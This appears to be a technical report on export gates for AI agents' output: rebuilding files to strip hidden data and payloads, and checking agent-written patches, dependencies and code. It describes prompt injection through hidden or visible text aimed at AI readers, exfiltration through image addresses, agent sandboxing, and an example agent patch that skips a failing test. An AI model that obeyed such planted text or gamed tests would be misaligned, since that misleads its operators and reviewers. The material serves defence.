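| Obscured text and images | White text on white; anything behind a picture | Remove what the tool finds, then review by hand |
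| Comments in the file's code | Notes left by the software that made it | Regenerate the file |
| Unreferenced data | Almost anything, stored between the real objects | Regenerate the file |

Links are not on the list, but the agency's procedure sets Acrobat to ask before it contacts any website.

The last two rows show why deleting known items is not enough. No menu shows unreferenced data, and the only practical way to remove it is to rewrite the file without it. NSA warns that obscured content remains a risk even then. Acrobat's tool removed text that matched the background exactly or nearly, but it kept text just outside its tolerance and every image hidden behind another image. Overlapping images can be legitimate, because the top one may be partly transparent.

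Redacting visible text is a separate task, and people have often got it wrong by covering the words instead of deleting them. For this reason, Australia's signals agency, then called DSD, tested Acrobat's redaction function and could not recover text redacted in the recommended way.

Office files can also contain hidden data. Microsoft says its Document Inspector, a tool built into Office, looks for comments, tracked revisions, earlier versions and hidden text in Word, off-slide content and presenter's notes in PowerPoint, and hidden worksheets in Excel. It can also find custom data that isn't visible in the document. Reveal's *Hidden Content Descriptions* adds database queries, linked objects and "extreme cells" in spreadsheets, and notes that a linked sound or video file stores a path that may be sensitive. A link in an agent's file could therefore disclose the name of an internal server.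 The active parts of Office files are macros, embedded programs, formulas and links that fetch data. The NSA's *Microsoft Office XP/2003 Executable Content Security Risks and Countermeasures* (Sovereign, 2005) warned about macros and embedded programs.

NSA later published separate inspection and sanitisation guides for people who build filters, including one for Office 2007 and its Open XML formats (2010), one for PDF (2011) and several for image formats. Some of the guides sort the risks of each feature into data attack, data hiding and data disclosure. These correspond roughly to payloads, deliberate leaks and accidental leaks, so a designer can use the guides for both of the gate's jobs, stopping attacks and stopping leaks.

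Even security agencies clean files badly. *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (Adhatarao and Lauradoux, 2021) examined 39,664 PDFs published by 75 agencies. Only seven of the agencies cleaned their files first, and 65% of the cleaned files still held sensitive information, according to SoS-VO's *Not Just Hands, Your PDFs Also Need to be Sanitized*. Much of it was fairly minor, such as authors' names and software versions, though these help an attacker choose a target. The agencies had removed what they thought important and left the rest, as usually happens when people work from a list of things to delete.

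### The four steps

Rebuilding a file takes four steps:

1. **Extract.** A parser reads the original and puts its content into a simple structure, such as rows of typed values for a table. The parser is the part that meets a hostile file, so it needs the isolation described earlier.
2. **Discard.** No part of the original goes any further. The gate may keep a locked copy for investigators.
3. **Write.** A program that belongs to the company creates a new file from the extracted content, using a small set of features.
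4. **Verify.** A separate program checks the result against a strict format.

People are most tempted to undo the second step. SecureIQLab, a testing company, observes that virtually any good product can deliver the unprocessed document if the rebuilt one no longer works, for example through an administrator's override. That may be reasonable for a contract from a customer who cannot be reached. But an agent can always produce the file again, so the gate should have no override and should request a simpler version instead.

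It may be worth verifying the data before the third step as well as after it. Everfox's *Content Disarm & Reconstruction Solutions* describes checking the extracted information and only then building the file. The data is simplest at that point, and if the extractor and the writer run on different machines, an attacker who controls the extractor can send the writer only well-formed content. A check on the finished file catches the writer's mistakes. For a refund sheet, both checks are a few lines of code, so the company may as well run them.

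### Three strengths of rebuilding

Products sold as content disarm and reconstruction differ in how much of the original file they keep. The mildest kind strips active content and leaves the rest mostly as it was. A stronger kind rebuilds the file from a restricted model, a short description of what a file may contain, such as paragraphs, tables and pictures. The strongest kind turns each page into an image.

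| | Strip active content | Rebuild from a restricted model | Convert pages to pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes | Macros, scripts and other listed parts | Everything outside the model | Everything that does not show on the page |
| Formulas | Usually survive | Survive only if the model includes them | Lost |
| Accessibility | Mostly survives | Survives if the model includes headings and picture descriptions | Lost; text recognition restores part of it |
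| Digital signatures | Broken | Broken | Lost |
| Editing | Still possible | Possible, in a simpler file | Impractical |
| Leaves | Unlisted hidden data and malformed structures | Text, values and pictures | Anything visible |

The original signature fails in all three cases because it covers the file's exact content, which the gate has changed. The gate can sign the new file, but that signature only shows who rebuilt it.

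Stripping is the least disruptive method for users, but its protection is the hardest to judge from outside because it depends on the settings. OPSWAT's *Advanced Configurations*, a manual for one widely sold product, explains that an administrator can choose what to remove from each file type, for example macros but not hyperlinks. Two companies with the same product can therefore have different protection. Stripping also keeps any structure not listed as active, including a malformed font or image that might crash a viewer.

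Under a restricted model, a feature survives only if somebody decided to include it. Images are a good example. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) describes ImSan, a tool that counters polyglots (files that fit two formats at once) by using a common Python library to read an image and write a new one. The new image has nothing before or after the picture or in its comment areas, all places where a second file could hide. The tool handles 21 formats, though an export gate would be better off allowing only two or three.

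The picture survives rebuilding, including any data hidden in its colours. It may also hold more detail than the reader can see. If an agent shrinks a screenshot of a customer's account to a thumbnail in a report, the file can still contain the full-size screenshot. The NSA addresses this by downsampling, which means storing the picture at roughly the resolution at which it appears. Downsampling may also disturb data hidden in the colours, but not reliably.

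### Dangerzone and its audit

Dangerzone is an open-source program that converts an office document to a PDF, the PDF to raw pixels, and the pixels to a new PDF. Micah Lee developed it for journalists, who have to open files from strangers, and compared it to printing a document and scanning it back in, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Making electronic documents safer to work with*. The foundation has maintained the program since 2022.

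The middle form is what makes the method strong. An A4 page at 150 dots per inch is 1,240 by 1,754 pixels. With three bytes for the colour of each pixel, that makes

1,240 × 1,754 × 3 = 6,524,880 bytes.

If a page is sent as raw RGB pixels, a verifier that knows the page size can reject it for being even one byte too long or too short. Nothing else needs checking, because every byte value is a valid amount of red, green or blue. Most other formats are more complex, so a parser can make mistakes in reading them.

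The weak point is the first conversion, when LibreOffice or another large program opens the hostile document. Include Security, an independent company, spent 12 days assessing Dangerzone in December 2023. Its *Security Assessment of Dangerzone’s Web and Client Applications* (2024) lists ten findings, three rated low risk and seven informational. One of the low-risk findings concerned old encryption protocols on the project's website, and another concerned the permissions of the Mac version.

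The remaining low-risk finding, and the one that matters most to an export gate, was that Dangerzone had not switched off macros or embedded objects in LibreOffice. Its developers had not known that the settings existed. A malicious document could therefore have run code inside the container during conversion. The container blocked all outgoing network connections, which is presumably why the rating stayed low. Include Security also found outdated libraries and network tools that the container did not need. A company that builds its own converter should expect to make the same mistakes and should rely more on isolation than on finding every setting.

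The isolation also needs upkeep. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone 0.9.1* describes a release that enforces the project's own limits on system calls on every platform, after a new version of Docker Desktop introduced a regression. The foundation's *Dangerzone receives favorable audit* acknowledges that a powerful attacker may exploit a flaw for which no update exists. One audit is modest evidence for a program that has changed a good deal since 2023, but most rebuilding tools have less public evidence.

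After an audit of SecureDrop, its system for receiving documents from sources, Freedom of the Press Foundation plans to run documents through Dangerzone before printing them (*Security audit of new SecureDrop Inbox completed*). A printer also parses the files it receives, so it belongs in the inventory of consumers.

### How well rebuilding tools perform

The largest public measurement comes from CISA, which ran email attachments through three commercial products in a row. In a 2019 pilot covering more than 28,000 files, this reduced what CISA called risk content by 93%. A second pilot in 2021 covered mail to university students and employees. Risk indicators appeared in 6% of the students' files and 7.9% of the employees', and risk content fell by 98%, TechTarget reported.

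The 98% reduction came from static analysis, which examines a file without opening it. Votiro's *Insights from CISA’s Study on CDR* reports a reduction of only 52–74%, depending on the file type, when the testers opened the rebuilt files and watched what happened (dynamic analysis). Votiro sells rebuilding software, so it had no reason to understate the result. CISA's *Wanna Get Malware Out of Emails* (2023), the abstract of the agency's conference talk, gives a range of 74–98%, which appears to leave out the file types that did worst.

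One likely reason for the gap is that static analysis counts suspicious parts, such as macros, and the products remove those parts. Dynamic analysis is closer to what a recipient cares about, although it may also count harmless behaviour as risky. CISA measured three products together, so neither figure measures what a single product would achieve.

Vendors report better numbers. OPSWAT (2026) announced in September that the testing lab AV-Comparatives had recorded a 100% result for its product in more than 300 test cases across about 50 formats. It said that SE Labs and SecureIQLab had recorded the same result earlier. SE Labs' *Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)* reports that the lab's testers hid threats in office documents, web pages and archives. SecureIQLab's *OPSWAT CDR Report Q3 2024* (2024) covers productivity files.

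A product with a perfect score in a test of this size can still fail on some attacks. If it fails on a share *p* of attacks, the chance that it passes *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 cases, that chance is below 5% when *p* is above about 1%, so a perfect score makes a higher failure rate unlikely, provided the cases resembled real attacks. But if the cases were divided evenly over 50 formats, each format had only six, and at the same 5% threshold, six passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% for any one format. The test also covered attacks but not leaks, and its result applies to the tested configuration, which a buyer may have relaxed to keep hyperlinks working.

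Academic work has not filled the gap. According to *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of RTF Files a Zero File Trust Methodology*, the literature stresses the importance of rebuilding without examining its effectiveness or drawbacks. The paper's own measurements concern RTF, an older word-processing format. The researchers who studied polyglot files left testing commercial tools to future work. A company choosing a product should therefore run its own trial on files its agents have produced, and open the results in the programs its staff use.

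### Text that survives rebuilding

No method of rebuilding changes the meaning of a document's text. If the billing report is wrong about which piece of code is at fault, the rebuilt report will contain the same mistake and look more official. A sentence addressed to an AI model, such as the search assistant that reads every report on the shared drive, will also remain in the rebuilt file.

Rebuilding does help when this text is invisible to people. NSA used white text on a white page as an example of a leak, because anyone could copy the text out. An AI reader can extract it just as easily. Pixel conversion removes text that matches the background exactly, though text recognition might still pick up faint letters that a person would overlook. A filter that keeps real text can make a picture of each page, run text recognition on it and compare the results with the words in the file. Recognition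 makes mistakes, so the filter can ignore a few differences, but it should send any paragraph that appears only in the file to a reviewer.

Invisible characters are a related problem. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some that don't appear on the screen, but a model may still receive them in its input. NSA published guidance on Unicode's security risks in 2018. The simplest defence is a list of permitted characters. An English billing report needs letters, digits, punctuation and a few currency signs. A list that short would damage names in Persian or Hindi, which legitimately use invisible joining characters, so a company with such customers needs a rule for each script. Source code has a similar problem, which the checks on patches have to handle.

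Remote images can leak information without any script. When a viewer fetches a picture from the web, whoever runs the server can see that someone has opened the file, and the picture's address can also carry data. A rebuilt file should therefore embed its pictures rather than link to them. Chat windows and AI assistants that display formatted text need the same restriction, because an assistant misled by a document might put private data into an image address in its answer, and the window would send out that data when it fetched the image.

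The usual defence for the remaining visible text is a label telling the reading model to treat it as untrusted. The label should be stored apart from the text, so that nothing in the document can imitate the end of the untrusted passage. Labels probably help, but a model may still disregard them, and according to Anthropic's figures, repeated attempts do succeed against well-defended models. It is safer to limit what the reading model can do. A sentence in a report could lead an assistant that only answers questions to give a wrong answer about refunds. It could do serious harm, even when labelled, if the assistant can also send email or approve payments.

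### The refund sheet

Suppose the agent's workbook has two worksheets. The visible one lists 2,000 refunds. The other holds the full billing history of every refunded customer, and the agent has hidden it to keep the workbook tidy. Each refund is a formula that subtracts the correct charge from the actual one, using figures from the hidden sheet. Even without an attack, the file would give the finance team, and anyone they forward it to, several thousand lines of customer data.

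Rebuilding the spreadsheet from a restricted model solves the problem. The extractor reads only the account number, amount and reason code columns from the visible sheet. Stripping macros would change nothing, because the spreadsheet has none.

A workbook normally stores each formula with its last calculated result, but the result may not match the formula if a script wrote the file without recalculating it. The extractor should recalculate the formulas in isolation and compare the results with the stored ones. If the stored refund is 12.50 and the recalculated one is 21.50, the row goes to quarantine, because the correct figure can be determined only from the agent's working. It is easier to tell the agent in advance to write plain values instead of formulas.

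Spreadsheet programs treat some text in a plain text table as formulas, and they tend to drop leading zeros, so account 00481516 becomes 481516. The strict row format already rules out formulas. To protect the zeros, the gate should write a new workbook with the account column marked as text. The payment program can use a plain text table made from the same rows.

The verifier then opens the new workbook with a different reader, checks all 2,000 rows against the format, and confirms that the row count and total match what the extractor found. The clerk can no longer see how each refund was calculated. If finance wants to see this, the gate can pass two more columns, the actual and the correct charge, into a template whose formulas the company wrote.

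### The PDF report

Converting the report to pixels would be safest, but it would annoy almost everyone who received it. The accountants could not copy a figure or search for a customer type, and a colleague who uses a screen reader would depend on text recognition. The twelve pages would also take up 78 MB before compression.

Leaving scripts in a document and relying on the viewer to contain them is too weak. Nextgov's *NSA* (2022) reports that NSA had softened its position by 2022, advising that Protected Mode, which confines Adobe's reader, would reduce some of the risk of allowing JavaScript. That advice suits an organisation that manages every computer involved. The billing company does not, and a bug report does not need scripts.

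A restricted document model fits better, and the company can avoid parsing a PDF. The agent sends the text, with simple marks for headings, and its charts as separate images. The gate checks the characters, rebuilds the images at their final display size, and lays out the PDF with its own software. This PDF has no attachments, layers, earlier versions or unreferenced data, because the gate's software never adds any. It can also include the heading structure that screen readers use.

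Text in a chart's description can escape review because screen readers and AI models read it but most people never see it. The gate can print each description as a caption under its chart, so that the reviewer and the managers read the same words as the software.

Sometimes the agent has to pass on a PDF that it did not write, such as a customer's letter of complaint. Pixel conversion is the right choice here because nobody needs to edit the letter and its origin is unknown. The search service should then index the recognised text as untrusted, and the assistant should be able to quote the letter but not issue the refund the customer requests.

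## Bringing code changes back into a repository

The gate can rebuild a report by keeping the words and dropping any scripts, but it can't do the same with a patch, because the patch is itself code. A filter that removed all active content would remove the billing fix. A strict grammar doesn't help much either, because a line that refunds the wrong customer is as valid as one that refunds the right customer, so somebody has to judge what the code will do when it runs.

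The reviewer's judgement is worth little unless the code that enters the repository is exactly the code they read. Ensuring this is a mechanical problem, and a gate can solve most of it. The two versions can differ because the reviewer's tool and Git parse the patch differently, because a file changes between approval and writing, or because a link redirects a write to another folder. The screen can also show the reviewer something different from what the compiler will parse.

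### Tracekit Box's patch pipeline

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that deals with most of these problems. The system runs each job in a small virtual machine with no network card. A program called the signer, which the agent cannot reach, allows or refuses each action that crosses the boundary and keeps a signed record of it.

The agent works on a copy of the project that leaves out Git's own folder and any credential files. Its changes go into a separate layer on top of that copy, and a program in the virtual machine turns the layer into a patch. Box treats the patch as hostile. Once the machine has stopped, Box handles the patch in six steps:

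1. **Parse it strictly.** Box's own parser accepts only clean, relative paths inside the project.
2. **Compare with Git's reading.** Git reads the same patch in an empty folder, and Box refuses the patch if the two readings differ.
3. **Build the result elsewhere.** Git produces the new files in a scratch area without the user's configuration, so none of the user's hooks or filters run on the agent's work.
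4. **Decide on every file.** The signer receives each file's path and hash, and whether it is a link or a deletion. One refusal stops the whole patch.
5. **Check the project again.** If a file there has changed during the decisions, Box stops before it writes anything.
6. **Write the files.** Box writes each file itself, completely or not at all, and never through a parent folder that is really a link to somewhere else.

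The second step resembles the comparison of two ZIP readers, but it gives a stronger result. With a ZIP, the gate can only guess which reader the recipient uses. Here Git itself builds the files, so Box's reading of the patch needs to match Git's. The comparison is useful because the two can disagree. In one case found in testing, Box took part of a patch to mean that a file was being created or deleted, while Git took it as an ordinary file name. Box now refuses such patches.

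Some files need the operator's explicit consent as well as the signer's, because they affect the agent's next run or start programs on other machines.

| Kind | Files that need consent in Tracekit Box |
|---|---|
| Automation | GitHub workflows and actions; GitLab and CircleCI settings; Husky, Lefthook and pre-commit hook settings |
| Git's behaviour | `.gitignore`, `.gitattributes`, `.gitmodules` |
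| The next run | Box's own settings, `.envrc`, development-container settings, VS Code tasks, `.cargo/config.toml`, `.yarnrc.yml` |
| Credentials | `.npmrc`, `.netrc`, `*.pem`, `*.key` and similar files |

Like any list of forbidden names, this one is incomplete. It omits ordinary package manifests and the instruction files that coding agents read at startup. A fixed list also cannot include a folder whose location depends on the user. One example is the hooks folder set in the user's global Git settings, which Box refuses writes to as a result of a late review. This problem is similar to the path problem Pillar found in Cursor.

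All 13 of Box's end-to-end checks passed on real hardware, in 28.5 seconds including startup. Only two of them involve file changes, and both use harmless changes, so they show that Box lets legitimate work through. Ghosh relies on unit tests and fuzzing to test how Box handles hostile patches. Fuzzing feeds a program many generated inputs and checks that some property holds for all of them. The project has 15 fuzz targets, one of which checks that Box's parser finds every path that Git finds in an accepted patch. Fuzzing found nine problems, all since fixed, including six in the network proxy and one in the patch parser.

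Nobody has yet told a capable agent to try to escape from a box, so the tests cover only the attacks that the developers and their tools identified. Box also has no rollback, so if a write fails halfway, it lists the files it has written and leaves them in place. A company can avoid most of this problem by applying the patch to a fresh, disposable copy of the repository. The virtual machine software also runs without the extra confinement its makers provide, which Ghosh calls the most important missing piece of defence in depth.

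### The defaults on GitHub

Most companies will face these questions on a hosting service such as GitHub. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent puts its work on a branch, a separate line of changes, and opens a pull request, which asks people to review the branch and merge it. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the agent can push to only one branch per task and never to the default branch. GitHub also tells enterprises that the agent cannot merge pull requests.

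GitHub also offers Agentic Workflows, in which the agent has no write access. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that the agent uses a structured file to request a change, and a separate job with its own permissions carries it out. The table compares the defaults.

| | Tracekit Box | Copilot cloud agent | Agentic Workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What writes the change | Box, on the host | The agent, to its own branch | A separate job, to a new branch |
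| Sensitive files | Need the operator's consent | Left to the reviewers | Blocked |
| The project's automated workflows | Not covered | Wait for approval by someone with write access | Do not start |
| Who approves the result | The signer, and the operator for sensitive files | Someone other than the person who set the task | Whoever reviews the draft pull request |

The workflows in the third row are jobs that GitHub runs automatically when code changes, often with access to passwords and tokens. If they ran without approval, the agent's code could reach those secrets before anybody had read it. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting, available since March 2026, that lets administrators skip the approval so that teams get test results sooner. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository.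 The billing company can get quick results by running its tests inside the sandbox, so it has little reason to take that risk.

If a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked the agent for a change does not count, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. This prevents one person from using an agent to add code without anyone else's approval.

Another AI model may now supply the missing approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced this option in September. It is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. New commits (saved sets of changes) cancel Copilot's approval, just as they cancel a human reviewer's. In its card for Copilot, GitHub still tells customers to use the reviews to supplement human ones, "not to replace them". That is the better advice for payment code, because a hostile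 comment that misled the model writing the patch might also mislead the model reviewing it, particularly if both are built on the same underlying model.

Agentic Workflows protect far more files than Box does. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists package manifests, lockfiles, agents' instruction files, the file that names required reviewers, and every top-level folder whose name starts with a dot. The last rule would also cover dot-named settings folders for future editors. The list includes `README.md` because agents often read it as context. A team can choose to have changes to protected files trigger a request for human review instead of an error. For a narrow task, it can also restrict a job to named files.

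If someone changes the project while the agent is working, Box stops, whereas Agentic Workflows try to merge the patch into the newer code. If the merge fails, they apply the patch to the older version and show the conflict in the pull request. Merging is more convenient, and it is sound as long as people review the merged result. Approving only the agent's original patch would not be enough, because two changes that merge cleanly can still break each other.

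### Characters that reviewers cannot see

Even an exact copy can mislead a reviewer. Unicode contains control characters that reverse the direction of text, so that a line of English can quote Arabic or Hebrew. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) showed that these characters can make the screen display code in a different order from the one the compiler reads, so a reviewer may see a different program from the one that is compiled. The problem affected most compilers, editors and code hosts.

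Their website, *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, recommends that programming languages forbid unterminated direction controls in comments and text strings, and that editors and hosts make the characters visible. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) announced a warning that October, and in May 2025 GitHub (2025) extended it to hidden text in general. Atlassian highlights direction controls in Bitbucket and its other products, and the editor Visual Studio Code highlights them by default.

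Warnings about hidden characters do not catch a visible letter that looks like another one. *detecting malicious unicode* (2025), a post by the lead developer of the download tool curl, describes a test in which a contributor replaced one letter of a web address with an identical-looking letter from another alphabet. No reviewer or automated check caught the change. GitHub's comparison view marked the line as changed, but nobody could see what had changed. GitHub told the project it was working on a fix.

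curl did not wait for it. An automated check now rejects every character outside basic ASCII, the plain English letters, digits and symbols, except for a short list of permitted sequences and files. The project first had to replace such characters in its test files with escape codes, which spell out a character's number in plain text. An export gate should copy this rule, with exceptions for translation files and anything else that needs other scripts. Where it does let such characters through, it should follow *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) and show the invisible ones to the reviewer as codes. The same goes for prompts that ask a person to approve a command. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that the operator could otherwise approve a command other than the one on the screen.

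Layout can hide code without unusual characters, for example by indenting a line so far that an editor does not display it. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) suggests running the source through a formatter before review. The gate must then release the formatted version, because that is what the reviewer read.

### Changed dependencies

A package manifest lists the outside packages a project uses. A tool generates the lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, including those that other packages depend on. One new line in a manifest can change hundreds of lines in the lockfile, and few reviewers will read them all.

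Both files can bring in code that never appears in the patch, and that code may run as soon as someone installs the package. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports a campaign from November 2026 in which attackers used 4,837 stolen accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories. Most of these were probes, but a malicious script ran and stole credentials in at least 1,835 repositories. The attackers started the script by changing a workflow, adding a new one, or attaching the script to an install hook for npm, the JavaScript package installer. npm reads these hooks from the package manifest, which Agentic Workflows protect but Box's list leaves out. The attack did not require an agent, but an agent's patch can change the same files.

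The company should therefore treat a new dependency as a request for a developer to review. The developer checks that the package exists, is the one the agent meant and is worth adding. The gate discards the agent's lockfile, and a job outside the sandbox writes a new one from the approved manifest, with install hooks switched off. Agentic Workflows can drop lockfiles from a patch automatically. The new lockfile may pick slightly different versions from those the agent used, so the company has to run the tests again rather than rely on the agent's results.

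Copilot's agent checks new dependencies for known vulnerabilities. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) says that this check is on by default, though administrators can switch it off. It helps catch old, flawed versions, but it would miss a malicious package published yesterday because that package has no known vulnerabilities.

### Binaries

A compiled program is much harder to review than its source, and few developers try. The simplest rule is to refuse every executable the agent sends, take its source instead, and build the program outside the sandbox. The agent can still hide something in the source, but a reviewer has a fair chance of finding it there.

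Building code means running parts of it, so the build machine should hold no secrets. Ghosh gives an example workflow with three jobs. The first runs the agent and holds the key to the AI model. The second runs the code the agent wrote and holds no secrets. The third can write to the repository and runs no code from it. With this split, a hostile build script can't steal secrets or change the repository. The jobs need to be separate because programs on the same machine can often read each other's credentials from settings and configuration files (GitHub, *Under the hood*, 2026).

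A standard compiler that the agent has never had access to is enough for a billing company. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust* describes a way to show that a compiler's program file matches its source, for companies that might worry their compiler is compromised.

Some binaries, such as pictures and fonts, have no source to build from. The gate can rebuild pictures as it does for reports. A font should come from its publisher, because malicious code is easy to hide in an unfamiliar binary. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *GhostAction Attackers Plant Credential Stealer Disguised as Font in 94 GitHub Repositories* described a credential stealer that attackers had disguised as a font and set to start through Visual Studio Code. A gate that checked file types or guarded the editor's settings might have stopped it.

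### Sorting the billing job's 14 files

A file should pass without human review only if the gate can produce it again from something already reviewed, or if its format is so narrow that a program can check everything in it. Very little code meets that standard. Suppose the patch contains these 14 files:

| Decision | Files | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 2 tables of test invoices | Every row fits a strict format, with account numbers from a range reserved for tests |
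| Automatic | 1 generated reference page | The gate generates the same page from the reviewed source |
| Reviewed | 4 billing source files | They decide what customers pay |
| Reviewed | 2 test source files | A weakened test can hide a fault |
| Reviewed | 1 package manifest | It adds a library for handling dates |
| Refused | 1 lockfile | The company writes its own |
| Refused | 1 compiled library | The company builds it from source |
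| Refused | 1 test settings file | It skips the test that still fails |
| Refused | 1 editor tasks file | It can start programs under developers' accounts, and the job did not call for it |

The gate should return the whole patch with the names of the four refused files, rather than merge the ten acceptable ones. The agent tested all 14 files together, so the ten may not work without the rest. The company can give the agent these rules in advance, as it does with the format rules.

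The agent then sends a patch of ten files. The company adds its own lockfile and compiled library, then runs every test, including the one the agent tried to skip, on a machine without secrets. If that test still fails, the bug is probably not fixed, and the company returns the patch to the agent. If it passes, a developer who did not set the task reviews the final commit. Any later change to the commit cancels the approval.

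## Judging what exported code will do when it runs

The developer who reviews the billing job's final commit has to predict what ten files will do when they run on real invoices. Scanners, tests and AI reviewers can help, but a theorem shows that none of them can give a certain answer for every program.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns what a program does rather than how its code looks. If some programs have a given behaviour and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. Sending out the customer list is one such behaviour, and so is misbehaviour under any workable definition.

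If a checker could always tell whether a program will send out the customer list, it could also tell whether any other program, P, eventually finishes. It would only have to check a new program that runs P with its output discarded and then sends the list, because the new program sends the list if and only if P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether any given program finishes. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle a checker could work through all its possible states, but there are far too many for this to help.

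The theorem rules out only a checker that handles every program, always answers and is always right, so a practical gate can give up one of these properties. It can tolerate some errors, as malware scanners do. It can refuse any file it can't decide on, which suits a gate that already fails closed. Or it can accept only programs written in a language restricted enough that an algorithm can always answer the question. Sometimes the company can avoid prediction altogether by running the patch on a test server with no network connection, which can't send out the customer list whatever the patch contains.

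Even a perfect prediction of what code will do would not show whether anybody wanted it to do that. Guo, Liu and colleagues call this the gap between capability and intent in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026). Their example is a standard function for starting other programs, which both build scripts and attackers' remote shells use. The billing patch is supposed to change what customers pay, so a change to payments cannot count as a sign of a malicious payload.

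### Five ways to examine a patch

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it | Customer data flowing to a network call, even on paths no test runs | Missing safeguards; code that the program assembles as it runs |
| Tests in a second sandbox | The files and connections the code opens during the test | Code that waits for a date, machine or input the test lacks |
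| Comparison with the requested change | Additions the job did not need, such as a network call in a rounding fix | Harm within code the job did need |
| Review by people | A refund rule that makes no business sense | Opaque files; flaws that depend on code outside the patch |
| Review by AI models | Links between files; behaviour that does not fit the stated purpose | Missing safeguards; anything that text in the patch persuades the model to ignore |

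The second sandbox should contain fake credentials and invented customer records, so that a payload has something to steal, and it should log every connection the code attempts. It should also copy the live system's settings and run the code with several simulated dates. These tests may still miss a payload that runs only under a condition the company hasn't tried.

The reviewer should compare the patch with the company's original request, because the agent's summary of the patch is part of what the gate is checking. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the title, comments and tests in a proposed change as untrusted. If a comment says that another function has already checked the account number, the reviewer still has to find that check.

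### Detection rates for malicious packages

Guo and colleagues ran 11 detection tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages from the npm registry. They report precision, the share of alarms that were correct. The last column here shows the share of harmless packages that each tool flagged, calculated from their results.

| Tool | Approach | Malicious packages caught | Harmless packages flagged |
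|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| Packj, trace mode | Also runs the package in a sandbox | 95.5% | 63.9% |
| IntelGuard | Shows a language model similar known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | Traces data from sensitive sources to the network | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| GENIE | Demands strict evidence of an attack | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | Asks a language model to judge the code alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |

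Packj's static mode would be useless for screening exported code because it also flags most harmless packages. IntelGuard and SocketAI both used the language model GPT-4.1 mini, yet IntelGuard caught more than twice as much malware. SocketAI tells the model to challenge its own findings, which often led it to reject correct ones. A buyer should therefore ask what evidence a tool gives its model as well as which model it uses.

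These rates are probably too optimistic for an agent's patch. About 80% of the malicious packages made no attempt to disguise themselves, and most existed only to do harm, whereas a payload in the billing patch might be two lines among several hundred useful ones. The experts who labelled the packages also looked mainly at places that GuardDog and another of the tested tools had marked, which may make GuardDog look more accurate than it is. Detectors can also lose accuracy quickly. One trained on older malware caught 87% of the 2021 packages but only 39% of those from 2023, because attackers had started writing shorter code that resembled harmless packages.

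Combining tools helped a little. The best combination had an F1 score of 97.0%, compared with 96.0% for IntelGuard alone. F1 penalises both missed malware and false alarms. Adding a noisy tool to a good one could make the result worse.

Language models are better at detecting malicious code than at identifying what makes it malicious. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, tested 13 models, most of them small or old by the standards of late 2026. The models caught most malicious packages but often flagged safe ones. Average F1 scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99, though each configuration was tested on only ten malicious files. The score was 0.69 for naming the type of malicious behaviour and 0.48 for identifying the specific signs of it in the code. Ryan and colleagues recommend using models to select packages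 for human review.

### Insecure code without an attacker

An agent can write a dangerous flaw by accident, and malware scans will rarely detect it because the code does nothing suspicious until somebody exploits it. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading agents on 450 programming tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities, with instructions that described what the software should do but never mentioned security. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the results worked, but only 16.4–25.1% both worked and passed the security tests. Claude Fable 5, which is no longer Anthropic's newest model, did best.

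Everyday code is unlikely to be this bad, because every task in the benchmark contained a known trap and the selection favoured hard tasks. The result was similar on SecureVibeBench, another benchmark of this kind, where the best agent produced correct and secure code in 23.8% of tasks, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that Schreiber and Tippe studied 7,703 GitHub files that people had attributed to AI tools, and found a weakness that a scanner could detect in 12.1% of them, with the highest rates in Python. That figure is closer to everyday use but omits any weaknesses the scanner could not recognise.

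Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never wrote secure code when security depended on a policy missing from their instructions. The billing company can fix part of this with little effort by stating its policies, for example that customers may see only their own refunds, and by testing each one. Written guidance can also help across jobs. Agents that had fixed a vulnerability reintroduced the same type in 26.7% of later sessions, and *PRECEPT* (2026) cut this to 11.5% with a set of security principles that it kept updating. Published secure-coding principles had not reliably prevented this.

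AI reviewers catch many of these flaws, but sometimes for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of vulnerable code changes, mostly from the history of real security fixes. Their reviewer, PRGuard, using a DeepSeek model, blocked 49 of 63 vulnerable changes and 4 of 50 clean ones. In 44 of the 63, it also identified the real flaw and supported the finding with evidence. On a partly different set of 31 changes, the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit blocked 24 but identified the real flaw in only 16.

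CodeRabbit's gap came mostly from changes that lacked a necessary check. It blocked 9 of these 14 changes but identified the missing check in only 3. It also identified none of the 7 flaws whose evidence lay outside the changed files. Static analysis did worse on this set. The standard security queries of CodeQL, GitHub's analysis tool, applied to 21 of the 31 changes and found none of the target flaws.

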